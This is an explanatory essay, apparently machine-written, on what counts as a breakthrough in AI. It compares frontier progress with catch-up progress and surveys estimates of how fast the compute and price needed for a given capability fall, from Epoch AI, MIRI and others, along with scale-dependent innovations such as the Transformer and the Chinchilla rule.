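# What counts as a technical breakthrough in AI, and how catching up differs from leading the frontier

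## What is the AI frontier, and what could "breakthrough" mean?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17%. Some observers called R1 a breakthrough, citing DeepSeek's reported cost of about $6 million to train V3, the model underneath it. Dario Amodei, head of the rival American developer Anthropic, responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

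That dispute is partly about numbers and partly about what people mean by "frontier" and "breakthrough". The AI frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. The public frontier counts only released models and can be well below the overall frontier, so a model that sets a public record may still trail a competitor's unreleased model. When Anthropic published internal measurements in December 2026, the charts included three models that it had not released. The newest scored well above the company's best public model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

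People also use "frontier" loosely, for the group of companies near the top. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk after the DeepSeek releases that three to five American companies, and now one Chinese company, could make "frontier or near-frontier models". A company can belong to this group for years without ever holding the record. Outsiders can check a claim about the frontier only if it uses the strict sense, a level on a stated date.

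### How a model gets its capabilities

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts those numbers through an enormous amount of arithmetic, and training compute is the amount of that arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). 机器之心 also reported a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, some of which pushed the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. "Most" allows for exceptions, as one commenter pointed out under backslashN's post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so the largest models may have used more. Compute and cost figures like this often cover only the final training run, which produced the released model, and leave out the experiments and failed runs before it.

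Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Researchers track pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, and lower is better on both.

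Post-training is everything after that. Its most important technique today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the well-graded behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Post-training also produced the reasoning models, o1 among the first, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

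Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of this second stage, which is large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's figures, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at about the same loss, yet GPT-4o scores 127 on a broad capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it.

Capability therefore has to be measured separately, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so held-out benchmarks keep their questions private. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and requires at least four results before it scores a model. Combining benchmarks makes the score steadier, but Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can still optimise for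 particular benchmarks, which leads the index to overestimate their models.

Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers and outsiders reach it through a paid service or an app. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, but the definition doesn't require them to trail. Open weights alone also aren't enough to establish what a model cost to train. Amodei noted that outsiders can verify the size of DeepSeek's V3 but not the amount of text it was trained on, and the training compute depends on both.

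### The scaling curve and three ways to improve on it

For a given set of methods and data, more training compute gives a more capable model, and the improvement is fairly smooth. The scaling curve is that relation. Amodei illustrates it with invented figures: a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so with C as the cost in millions of dollars:

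score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(C)

The simplest way to get a better model is to move along the curve by keeping the same recipe and spending more. This takes money, chips and a lot of engineering, but no new idea.

A developer can also shift the curve by using a more efficient method. If a method does the same job with half the compute, a twofold gain, the developer can reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. Or it can keep spending $10 million and score 46%, because a doubling adds 20 × log₁₀(2), or about 6 points. Amodei says that companies overwhelmingly choose the higher score because a smarter model is worth much more than the savings. He says frontier developers frequently find small gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes find twofold gains, and once in a long while find tenfold gains.

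Researchers fold the two routes into a single quantity:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a twofold efficiency gain has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the older method would have needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used an early version of this idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* to estimate how far someone would have had to scale up the models of 2012 to match those of 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and they estimated that methods had become 25 times more efficient, so effective compute had risen 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of their paper speculative, and the 25-fold estimate came from image recognition alone.

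Efficiency gains can come from better data as well as better model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of a yearly training recipe and a yearly public text collection from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better model design for a 3.7-fold gain. That is very little compute by current standards, and the scores were noisy, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a more efficient model uses a better algorithm.

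The other is hardware, whenever the figure is in dollars. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two steps from money to performance. Dollars buy computing operations on chips, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. If chips get cheaper, the dollar cost of a given score falls even if nobody has improved an algorithm.

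Some innovations make the curve steeper instead of shifting it left with its shape unchanged. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network on each piece of text, might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. This is a scale-dependent innovation, one whose efficiency gain grows with training compute. Experiments cited by Epoch AI show the same pattern. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, and found that the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. These runs were billions of times smaller than current ones, so they are poor evidence about the size of the advantage today. But they do show that a method's efficiency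 gain can be meaningless without a stated scale. They also show how an industry can appear to be inventing better methods when it is only building bigger models, which increase the gain from an old method.

Finally, developers sometimes find a new thing to scale, as they recently did with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Amodei called this a paradigm shift and observed that spending on it was still low in early 2025, when raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore make good reasoning models at the same time, provided they started with a strong pretrained model. Reasoning models also sped up progress at the frontier. Epoch AI found that after the first ones appeared in September 2024, the top ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

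Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that this acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, since reinforcement learning works best where a machine can grade the attempt. The frontier also combines the separate trends of several companies, following whichever is ahead. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the 2024 speed-up was specific to OpenAI, which pulled ahead and so became the frontier, and that Anthropic had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. If so, a change in the frontier's rate of progress can mean that one company has discovered something or that a different company has taken the lead.

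### Three tests that share one word

When people call a model a breakthrough they usually have one of these in mind:

- The model is the first to reach some capability.
- It reached its level more cheaply than the trend predicts.
- It introduced a new method that other developers then adopt.

An invented example shows how easily they can differ. On Amodei's curve, a company called Alder holds the record of 60% with a $100 million model. If the cost of any given score normally falls fourfold in a year, a score of 60% should cost $25 million twelve months later.

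Birch now scores 60% for $10 million, while the trend predicts a cost of $25 million. But Alder reached that score a year ago, and Birch saved the money by tuning software to its own unusual chips, which doesn't help anyone else. Cedar spends $250 million on the standard recipe and is the first to score 80%. But that cost is exactly what the trend predicts, and every developer already has the recipe. Dogwood scores only 40% and spends $5 million, twice what the trend predicts. But its new architecture turns out to be scale-dependent, and within two years every large developer has switched to it.

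Each of the three can fairly claim a breakthrough by one test but fails the other two. A fifth company that reaches 60% for $25 million with familiar methods passes none of the tests, though its result would still astonish anyone who remembered only that Alder spent $100 million.

Amodei, who was judging a competitor, saw V3 roughly as a case like that last company's. In the same essay, he called V3 "the real innovation" of the two DeepSeek releases and praised its engineering. These judgments are consistent because he was applying different tests.

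The tests also require different evidence. A claim to be first needs a dated record and a trusted benchmark, and even then it usually concerns only the public frontier. A claim to be cheap needs an honest account of the cost and an agreed trend to compare it with, but estimates of the trend differ so much that the same model can be above or below it depending on the estimate. Adoption takes time, so nobody could have applied that test to Dogwood in the week of its release, when most of the articles would have appeared.

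### Catching up and leading

Catching up means reaching a level of performance that some model already has, while leading means setting a new one. The rate of catch-up progress is how fast the compute or money needed to reach a fixed level, such as a score of 60% on a benchmark, falls over time. The rate of frontier progress is how fast the highest level reached by any model rises, regardless of how much compute or money that takes.

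The same efficiency gain contributes to both. Pilz and colleagues call the two results the access effect (an old level becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it) and the performance effect (a fixed budget buys a higher level). In the invented case, the fourfold gain brought 60% within reach of anyone with $25 million. Cedar used the same gain but spent $250 million, which bought as much as $1 billion would have at the old efficiency. That put it 20 points above Alder's record, with about 12 of those points from better methods and 8 from extra spending. Pilz and colleagues conclude that big spenders will tend to reach new capabilities first even as old ones spread, so long as everyone shares the same improvements. They make an exception for tasks with a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which leaves a leader little room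 to pull ahead.

Some gains help only followers, so a fall in the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability is not a reliable measure of progress at the frontier. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, and this can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level. But as Epoch AI points out, if the biggest run so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling from that model does not let anyone get beyond its level with another 10²⁵. The formula for effective compute wrongly implies that such a saving could also advance the frontier.

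A catch-up series can also miss progress, because it starts when a model first reaches a level and leaves out whatever made that level reachable. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network that set a record in 2012. They thought this might badly understate progress, because it left out how much AlexNet itself had improved on earlier methods. They also gave the example of the board game Go, where scaling up an older method to the level of DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. Nobody did this, so the saving doesn't appear in records of falling compute requirements.

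Progress at the frontier can also speed up or slow down while catch-up costs keep falling at the same rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for its own models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These figures cover only pretraining at one company, measured on text from its own codebase. If capability at the frontier has sped up to match, and a follower keeps improving at its old rate, its capability lag (the time it takes to reach a level after a leading model has) will grow with each new level.

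## How fast does the cost of a given capability normally fall?

Birch, the invented company that matched a year-old $100 million model for $10 million, beat the trend because costs in its industry fell fourfold a year. If costs normally fell tenfold a year, $10 million would be the expected cost, and if they fell sixtyfold, Birch would have spent six times the expected amount. Serious estimates for real language models cover all of these rates, so the choice of baseline can determine whether a cheap model is notable.

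Researchers quote the rate as a yearly factor or as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute or money needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. For a yearly factor r,

halving time in months = 12 × log(2) / log(r)

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, it halves every 7.6 months. At 10× a year, it halves every 3.6 months. In general, at a rate of r× a year, the compute needed should fall by a factor of r^(m/12) over m months. At 10× a year, a follower that reaches the same capability six months after the leader should need about a third of the leader's compute if it is only keeping up with the average rate of progress.

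Almost every estimate starts from a list of released models with their dates, scores and training compute, which is often itself an estimate. There are two common ways to calculate a rate from such a list.

### Drawing lines through the cheapest models

The direct way is to fix a score and watch the compute needed to reach it fall. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, at that time an average of ten benchmarks, and then went through these steps:

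1. Pick a score, such as 30, and list every model that reached it.
2. Go through the list by release date and keep a model only if it used less training compute than every earlier one.
3. Plot the logarithm of training compute against release date for the remaining models and fit a straight line. Its slope is the rate of decline.
4. Repeat at other scores and combine the slopes.

At a score of 30, the list had 31 models, five of which set a new low for compute between December 2024 and September 2025. The line through those five falls about 17-fold a year. MIRI calculated the yearly fall at twelve scores, from 5 to 60. The median was 16×, which means compute halved about every three months. The mean, weighted by MIRI's judgement, was 57× (rounded by MIRI to 60×), which means compute halved about every two months.

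One score band accounts for much of the gap between those two figures. At a score of 45, the line falls 30,000-fold a year. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band with far less, by Epoch AI's estimate. As MIRI acknowledges, nobody's methods improved tenfold in that week. Without this band, the same weights give about 25× a year instead of 57×.

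Some bands give implausible slopes. When MIRI added models with less certain compute estimates, the slope at a score of 50 came out at more than 10¹⁶ a year. Epoch AI shows how comparing models released close together can produce such values. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year. These extreme values have little effect on a median, so 16× is the better summary of MIRI's data, though each slope behind it is fitted to only two to eight models.

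A commenter on the analysis suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Many people think that both developers used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and almost any later model looks efficient next to these two. MIRI reran the numbers without them and got 44× for the weighted mean and still 16× for the median, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter also complained that the answers vary enormously with choices that shouldn't matter much, and this broader objection holds up better. MIRI replied that the spread is a reason to distrust any particular number, but that even the low end was generally above the 3× a year it used to believe. Its overall guess for the next year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

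The commenter also proposed separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a single average describes neither. That seems right, but it is hard to do because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish so little about their compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, isn't in the data because there is no good public estimate of its compute, though it would have reached Grok 3's band first and plausibly with less compute.

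Another worry is that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks. The index also puts old models at a disadvantage because it is weighted towards tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained for in 2023. MIRI accepts both points but argues that judging old models by the tasks people now care about makes sense. Epoch AI thinks benchmark tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because models generalise to some extent beyond the tests. The bias matters less for judging a company's claim if that claim also rests on public benchmark scores, because the same tuning inflates both the claim and the trend.

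The most awkward omission is the compute a model uses to answer, which is large for reasoning models. In MIRI's own sanity check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, and took about an eleventh of the training compute (7.8 × 10²³ FLOP against 8.6 × 10²⁴). But it wrote about seven times as much text during the tests, and MIRI estimates that running them cost about $38, roughly eleven times the $3.40 for the older model.

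MIRI doesn't think this is a serious problem, since running a model on one task is usually cheap in absolute terms. It cites a study in which AI-written cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. The commenter disagreed about tasks at the edge of what is economically useful, where running costs can decide whether anyone uses the model. MIRI's point is reasonable if the question is who can obtain a dangerous capability, but a company claiming to have made a capability cheap should count both costs.

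### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to write down an equation for how compute, time and performance are related and let all the models determine its constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard scaling law in which a model's loss L depends on its number of parameters N and on D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text:

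L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is a floor that no model can get below, and A, B, α and β are constants. More parameters or more text make the two fractions smaller. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow exponentially with a model's release date:

effective D = D × e^(g × years since the reference date)

Effective N has the same form but its own growth rate. A computer then searches for the constants and growth rates that best reproduce the losses of real models on three standard collections of text. The preferred version leaves out E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data.

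Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective text add. For example, if better methods doubled effective text every 12 months and effective parameters every 24 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The measured rate was similar. The pretraining compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. When Epoch AI presented the result, it pointed out that Moore's law, the old trend in computer chips, is a doubling every two years.

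With this kind of fit, the researcher doesn't have to choose a score, because the fit averages over levels of performance. But it needs a lot of good data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their equation, and the ten best together gave a median of 7.8 months and a much wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI now lists the study's interval as 1.5× to 64× a year, calculated from updated data.

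The 3× figure also covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023, before the first reasoning models. Even within that period, it is doubtful over long spans. It implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but the data show no gain as large as 10,000-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the statistical approach to newer models. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then related that score to training compute F with a simpler equation:

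capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k from families of models that share a recipe but differ in size isolates the effect of compute, and gives an average of 0.168. With k fixed, b can be calculated for every other model. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which means it halved every 4.6 months.

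Only three model families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. Llama and Llama 2 imply 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Including confidence intervals, the estimates range from 1× to 50×. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 figure as suspicious but finds no strong reason to exclude it. The line method gave a central estimate of 10× and a range of 2× to 400×, which the paper puts in an appendix as less reliable. MIRI finds it odd to rank the line method lower, since it uses more models than the twelve that determine k.

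The two groups also disagree about whether to include distilled models. *Rosetta Stone* excluded them because the final training run doesn't include the stronger model's compute, so part of the apparent saving comes from leaving that compute out. MIRI included them, arguing that developers will in practice use existing models to train new ones. Excluding them is sensible for measuring progress in methods, but it makes the baseline too slow for judging a follower, because distillation is one of the ordinary ways of catching up.

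*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) makes the most damaging criticism of the statistical method. The 2024 equation treats all developers' methods as equally good on a given date. But some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

Suppose a company with excellent methods needs only a modest amount of text, while a weaker rival needs a huge amount to match it. Their models have similar losses despite the difference in text, so the fit underestimates how much text matters. Too much of the improvement over the years is then attributed to better methods, and the estimated rate is too high. If the companies with the best methods also use the most text, the estimate is too low. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year is estimated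 as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimates the rate of progress. The study put β, the exponent for training text, at about 0.04, while experiments that hold methods constant put it at about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so a first rough calculation by Whitfill suggests that the study overstates the rate ninefold. Correcting for this would lengthen the headline halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

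Anson Ho, first author on both studies and the writer of Epoch AI's newsletter on the subject, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks the rate is several times a year, partly because different approaches give estimates of that size. One supporting comparison uses only OpenAI models, so differences between companies can't explain the result. With the same training compute as GPT-3, gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, which implies a rate of 2× to 5× a year. MMLU's questions are public, though, which may have inflated the newer model's score.

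### What prices measure

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, and they matter more to most users. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied each model's lowest price per token by the number of tokens it needed to complete a benchmark. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

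The price of a given level of performance fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. It fell 4.7× a year on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but that figure comes from 13 data points and its 90% interval runs from 0.7× (a price increase) to 32×. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the results as a fall of 5× to 10× a year, which halves the price every 3.6 to 5.2 months.

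Some of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, and some from sellers cutting their margins. Competition between hosting companies should keep the prices of open-weight models close to running costs, so those prices can be used to exclude the effect of margins. For a given score on GPQA Diamond, they fell 4.6× a year. If hardware costs fall by 30% a year, they account for a factor of 1.43 (1/0.7), which leaves 3.2×. The same calculation for mathematics gives 3.3×. Better models and software therefore cut the cost by about 3× a year, halving it roughly every seven months.

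This 3× figure depends a good deal on which models are counted. If we count every open-weight model, not just those that improved on earlier ones, the GPQA Diamond price fell only 1.2× a year, less than hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers designed many of those models for other goals, such as speed. The rate also varies with the score: models in the top band on GPQA Diamond became 31× cheaper per year, and those in the bottom band only 1.7×. We should therefore expect a faster normal price decline when a company matches a recent high score than when it matches an old, easy one.

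The price of using a model and the compute used to train it can move in opposite directions, as they did for the two Qwen models. A developer can also lower the price without any new methods by training a small model for much longer than would otherwise be sensible, which raises the training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that spending 10 to 100 times more on training can cut the cost of use roughly tenfold.

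Prices per token are even more misleading, because reasoning models use so many tokens. Tadepalli cites a study that found token prices falling 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and score. And while it gets cheaper to match older levels of performance, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the newest leading models on a benchmark was rising 3× to 18× a year.

### Which rate to use as a baseline

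In February 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter gave a best guess that the total training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls by 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho says the number might change from day to day. It is also not very independent of the 3× and 6× estimates, since Ho worked on all three.

Tadepalli's more recent estimate is much lower. It gives half the weight to the 3.2× price result and half to three results on training: the 2024 language-model study, a similar study of image recognition that found about 2.5× a year, and a set of experiments that retrained old designs. The pooled rate is about 2.5×, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. The heavy weight on prices makes sense for Tadepalli's purpose, which was to estimate the efficiency of running models for a calculation about AI doing AI research. But the pool leaves out MIRI's analysis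 and the *Rosetta Stone* estimate, which are the closest to what a follower's claim is about.

| Estimate | What falls | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | Training compute for a given capability score | 6× | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, median | Training compute for a given index score | 16× | 3.0 months |
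| MIRI, weighted mean | Training compute for a given index score | 57× | 2.1 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training compute for a given capability | 10× | 3.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | Price of running a benchmark | 5× to 10× | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open models without hardware gains | Price of running a benchmark | about 3× | about 7 months |
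| Tadepalli, pooled | Mostly the cost of running a model | 2.5× | 9.0 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* remarks on how closely three of the estimates near 3× a year agree, with halving times of 8 months (a study of pretraining up to 2023), 6 months (a guess by Amodei) and 7½ months (the price of running open models). Developers can trade training costs against running costs, so there is no particular reason for these figures to match, and their agreement is weak evidence for any one of them.

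*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports the retraining experiments in Tadepalli's pool, finds that most of the measured gain came from a few innovations whose benefit depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware over the same period. Tadepalli estimates that the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale is only about 2.6× over 2012–2023, or 9% a year.

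For a company that says it has matched a recent model with less training compute, the most defensible baseline is about 10× a year. The 3× estimate from 2024 leaves out post-training and most distillation, and even the commenter who criticized MIRI's method agreed that 3× was too low for catching up. But the 10× estimate should be reported with its interval of 2× to 50×. Matching a year-old score with a fifth of the compute is unremarkable if the rate is 10× but impressive if it is 2×. A model would have to use less than a fiftieth of the compute to be clearly ahead of the trend at every rate in the interval. A claim about the price of using a model should be compared with the 5× to 10× rate for prices, and a claim about the progress of methods at the frontier should be compared with a rate that excludes distillation.

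### A forecast for September 2026

In the argument over MIRI's analysis, MIRI and the commenter each forecast how much training compute it would take to roughly match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. That model, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The commenter predicted about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a nearly 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

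This can't be answered because the index has changed. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave its top-ranked model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 65, slightly below what DeepSeek's model had scored fourteen months earlier. Models had not got worse. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, far above o1's 142.5. So a score of 65 no longer represents the same ability, and on the current scale the forecast would require a cheap model to match the best in the world.

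To settle this, someone would have to run the ten old benchmarks on the small models of 2026 and estimate how much compute each model took. The result might not help much in determining which forecaster was right, because MIRI's 80% interval, 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, contains the commenter's entire interval. It would be a better test of the old 3× rate, which implies a minimum of about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just outside the range the commenter thought likely.

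## Which past advances stand out from the trend?

DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, training must have become about a million times more efficient over that period. Anson Ho, who proposed the 10× figure in Epoch AI's newsletter, finds this hard to reconcile with the models' designs. Both are Transformers. V3 uses mixture of experts and newer versions of several components, but these changes don't obviously account for a millionfold gain.

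That factor may be the combined effect of hundreds of small inventions, none of which deserves to be called a breakthrough. It may also come mostly from a few large ones, in which case most years contain no breakthrough even though the trend looks smooth. The most direct attempt to find out is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which a team at MIT published in November 2025 and revised in late 2026. The team rebuilt old designs, trained them alongside new ones and measured the difference.

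### The Transformer's growing advantage

Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A Transformer compares each token directly with all the earlier ones.

The MIT team trained both designs on the same web text, at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. For each design they took the best loss at each amount of compute C and fitted a curve:

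loss = 1.9 + A × C⁻ᵃ

Here 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below, A is a constant, and the exponent a determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for a Transformer built as in 2017, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers therefore improve at nearly the same rate, and the LSTM improves more slowly.

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss as the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives a gain proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

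The gains of 6.3× and 26× mentioned earlier come from the first version of the study, and extending its lines to 10²³ FLOP gives more than 20,000×. The revised version has 7.9× instead of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP. It extrapolates to a total gain of 3,360× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the compute budgets of 2023. That total is the product of three parts:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
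| From LSTM to the early Transformer | 352× |
| Rebalancing model size against data ("Chinchilla") | 3.7× |
| All other innovations the team tested | 2.6× |

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000× gain over the same period. The MIT team explains most of that gain on a logarithmic scale but leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

A smooth trend can therefore continue for years after the invention behind it. The team considers a series of ever larger modern Transformers with mixture of experts. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point with the first version's numbers. The gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400× with the actual growth in compute, but would have been only 155× if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.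 Even then, almost all of the gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

### Why the smaller innovations add up to so little

The team also took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The newer activation function (the formula applied inside each layer) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Changing the schedule for lowering the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

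Multiplying the gains reported for individual methods overestimates their combined effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reverting four components at once reduced efficiency by 1.33×, although the separate results predicted a 3.55× loss. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. It also found that papers introducing a method report much larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others, which is a good reason to discount a developer's figure for its own invention.

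The 2.6× for everything else may be too low, because the team assumed a constant 2× for mixture of experts, based on earlier literature. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20× at 10²⁰, and both found that the gain grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, but if the gain does grow with compute, mixture of experts is a third scale-dependent innovation.

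The experiments also stop at methods from 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes newer ones into account and guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, total less than 10×. A commenter disputes this in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, listing many recent techniques and crediting one, the Muon optimiser, with about 2× by itself. Even a total several times larger would leave the Transformer far ahead of anything else at large scale.

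### Chinchilla, or correcting a mistake

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others, then at OpenAI, recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

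With 10²³ FLOP of training compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens.

The MIT team used the 2022 scaling law to calculate how much compute the mistake wasted. By their formula, switching rules would cut a developer's compute by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. So the old rule was nearly harmless for the small models it was first proposed for, but wasted much more compute as developers scaled up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this is partly why nobody corrected it until 2022. The other likely reason is that finding the error took many large training runs.

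### Five orders of magnitude

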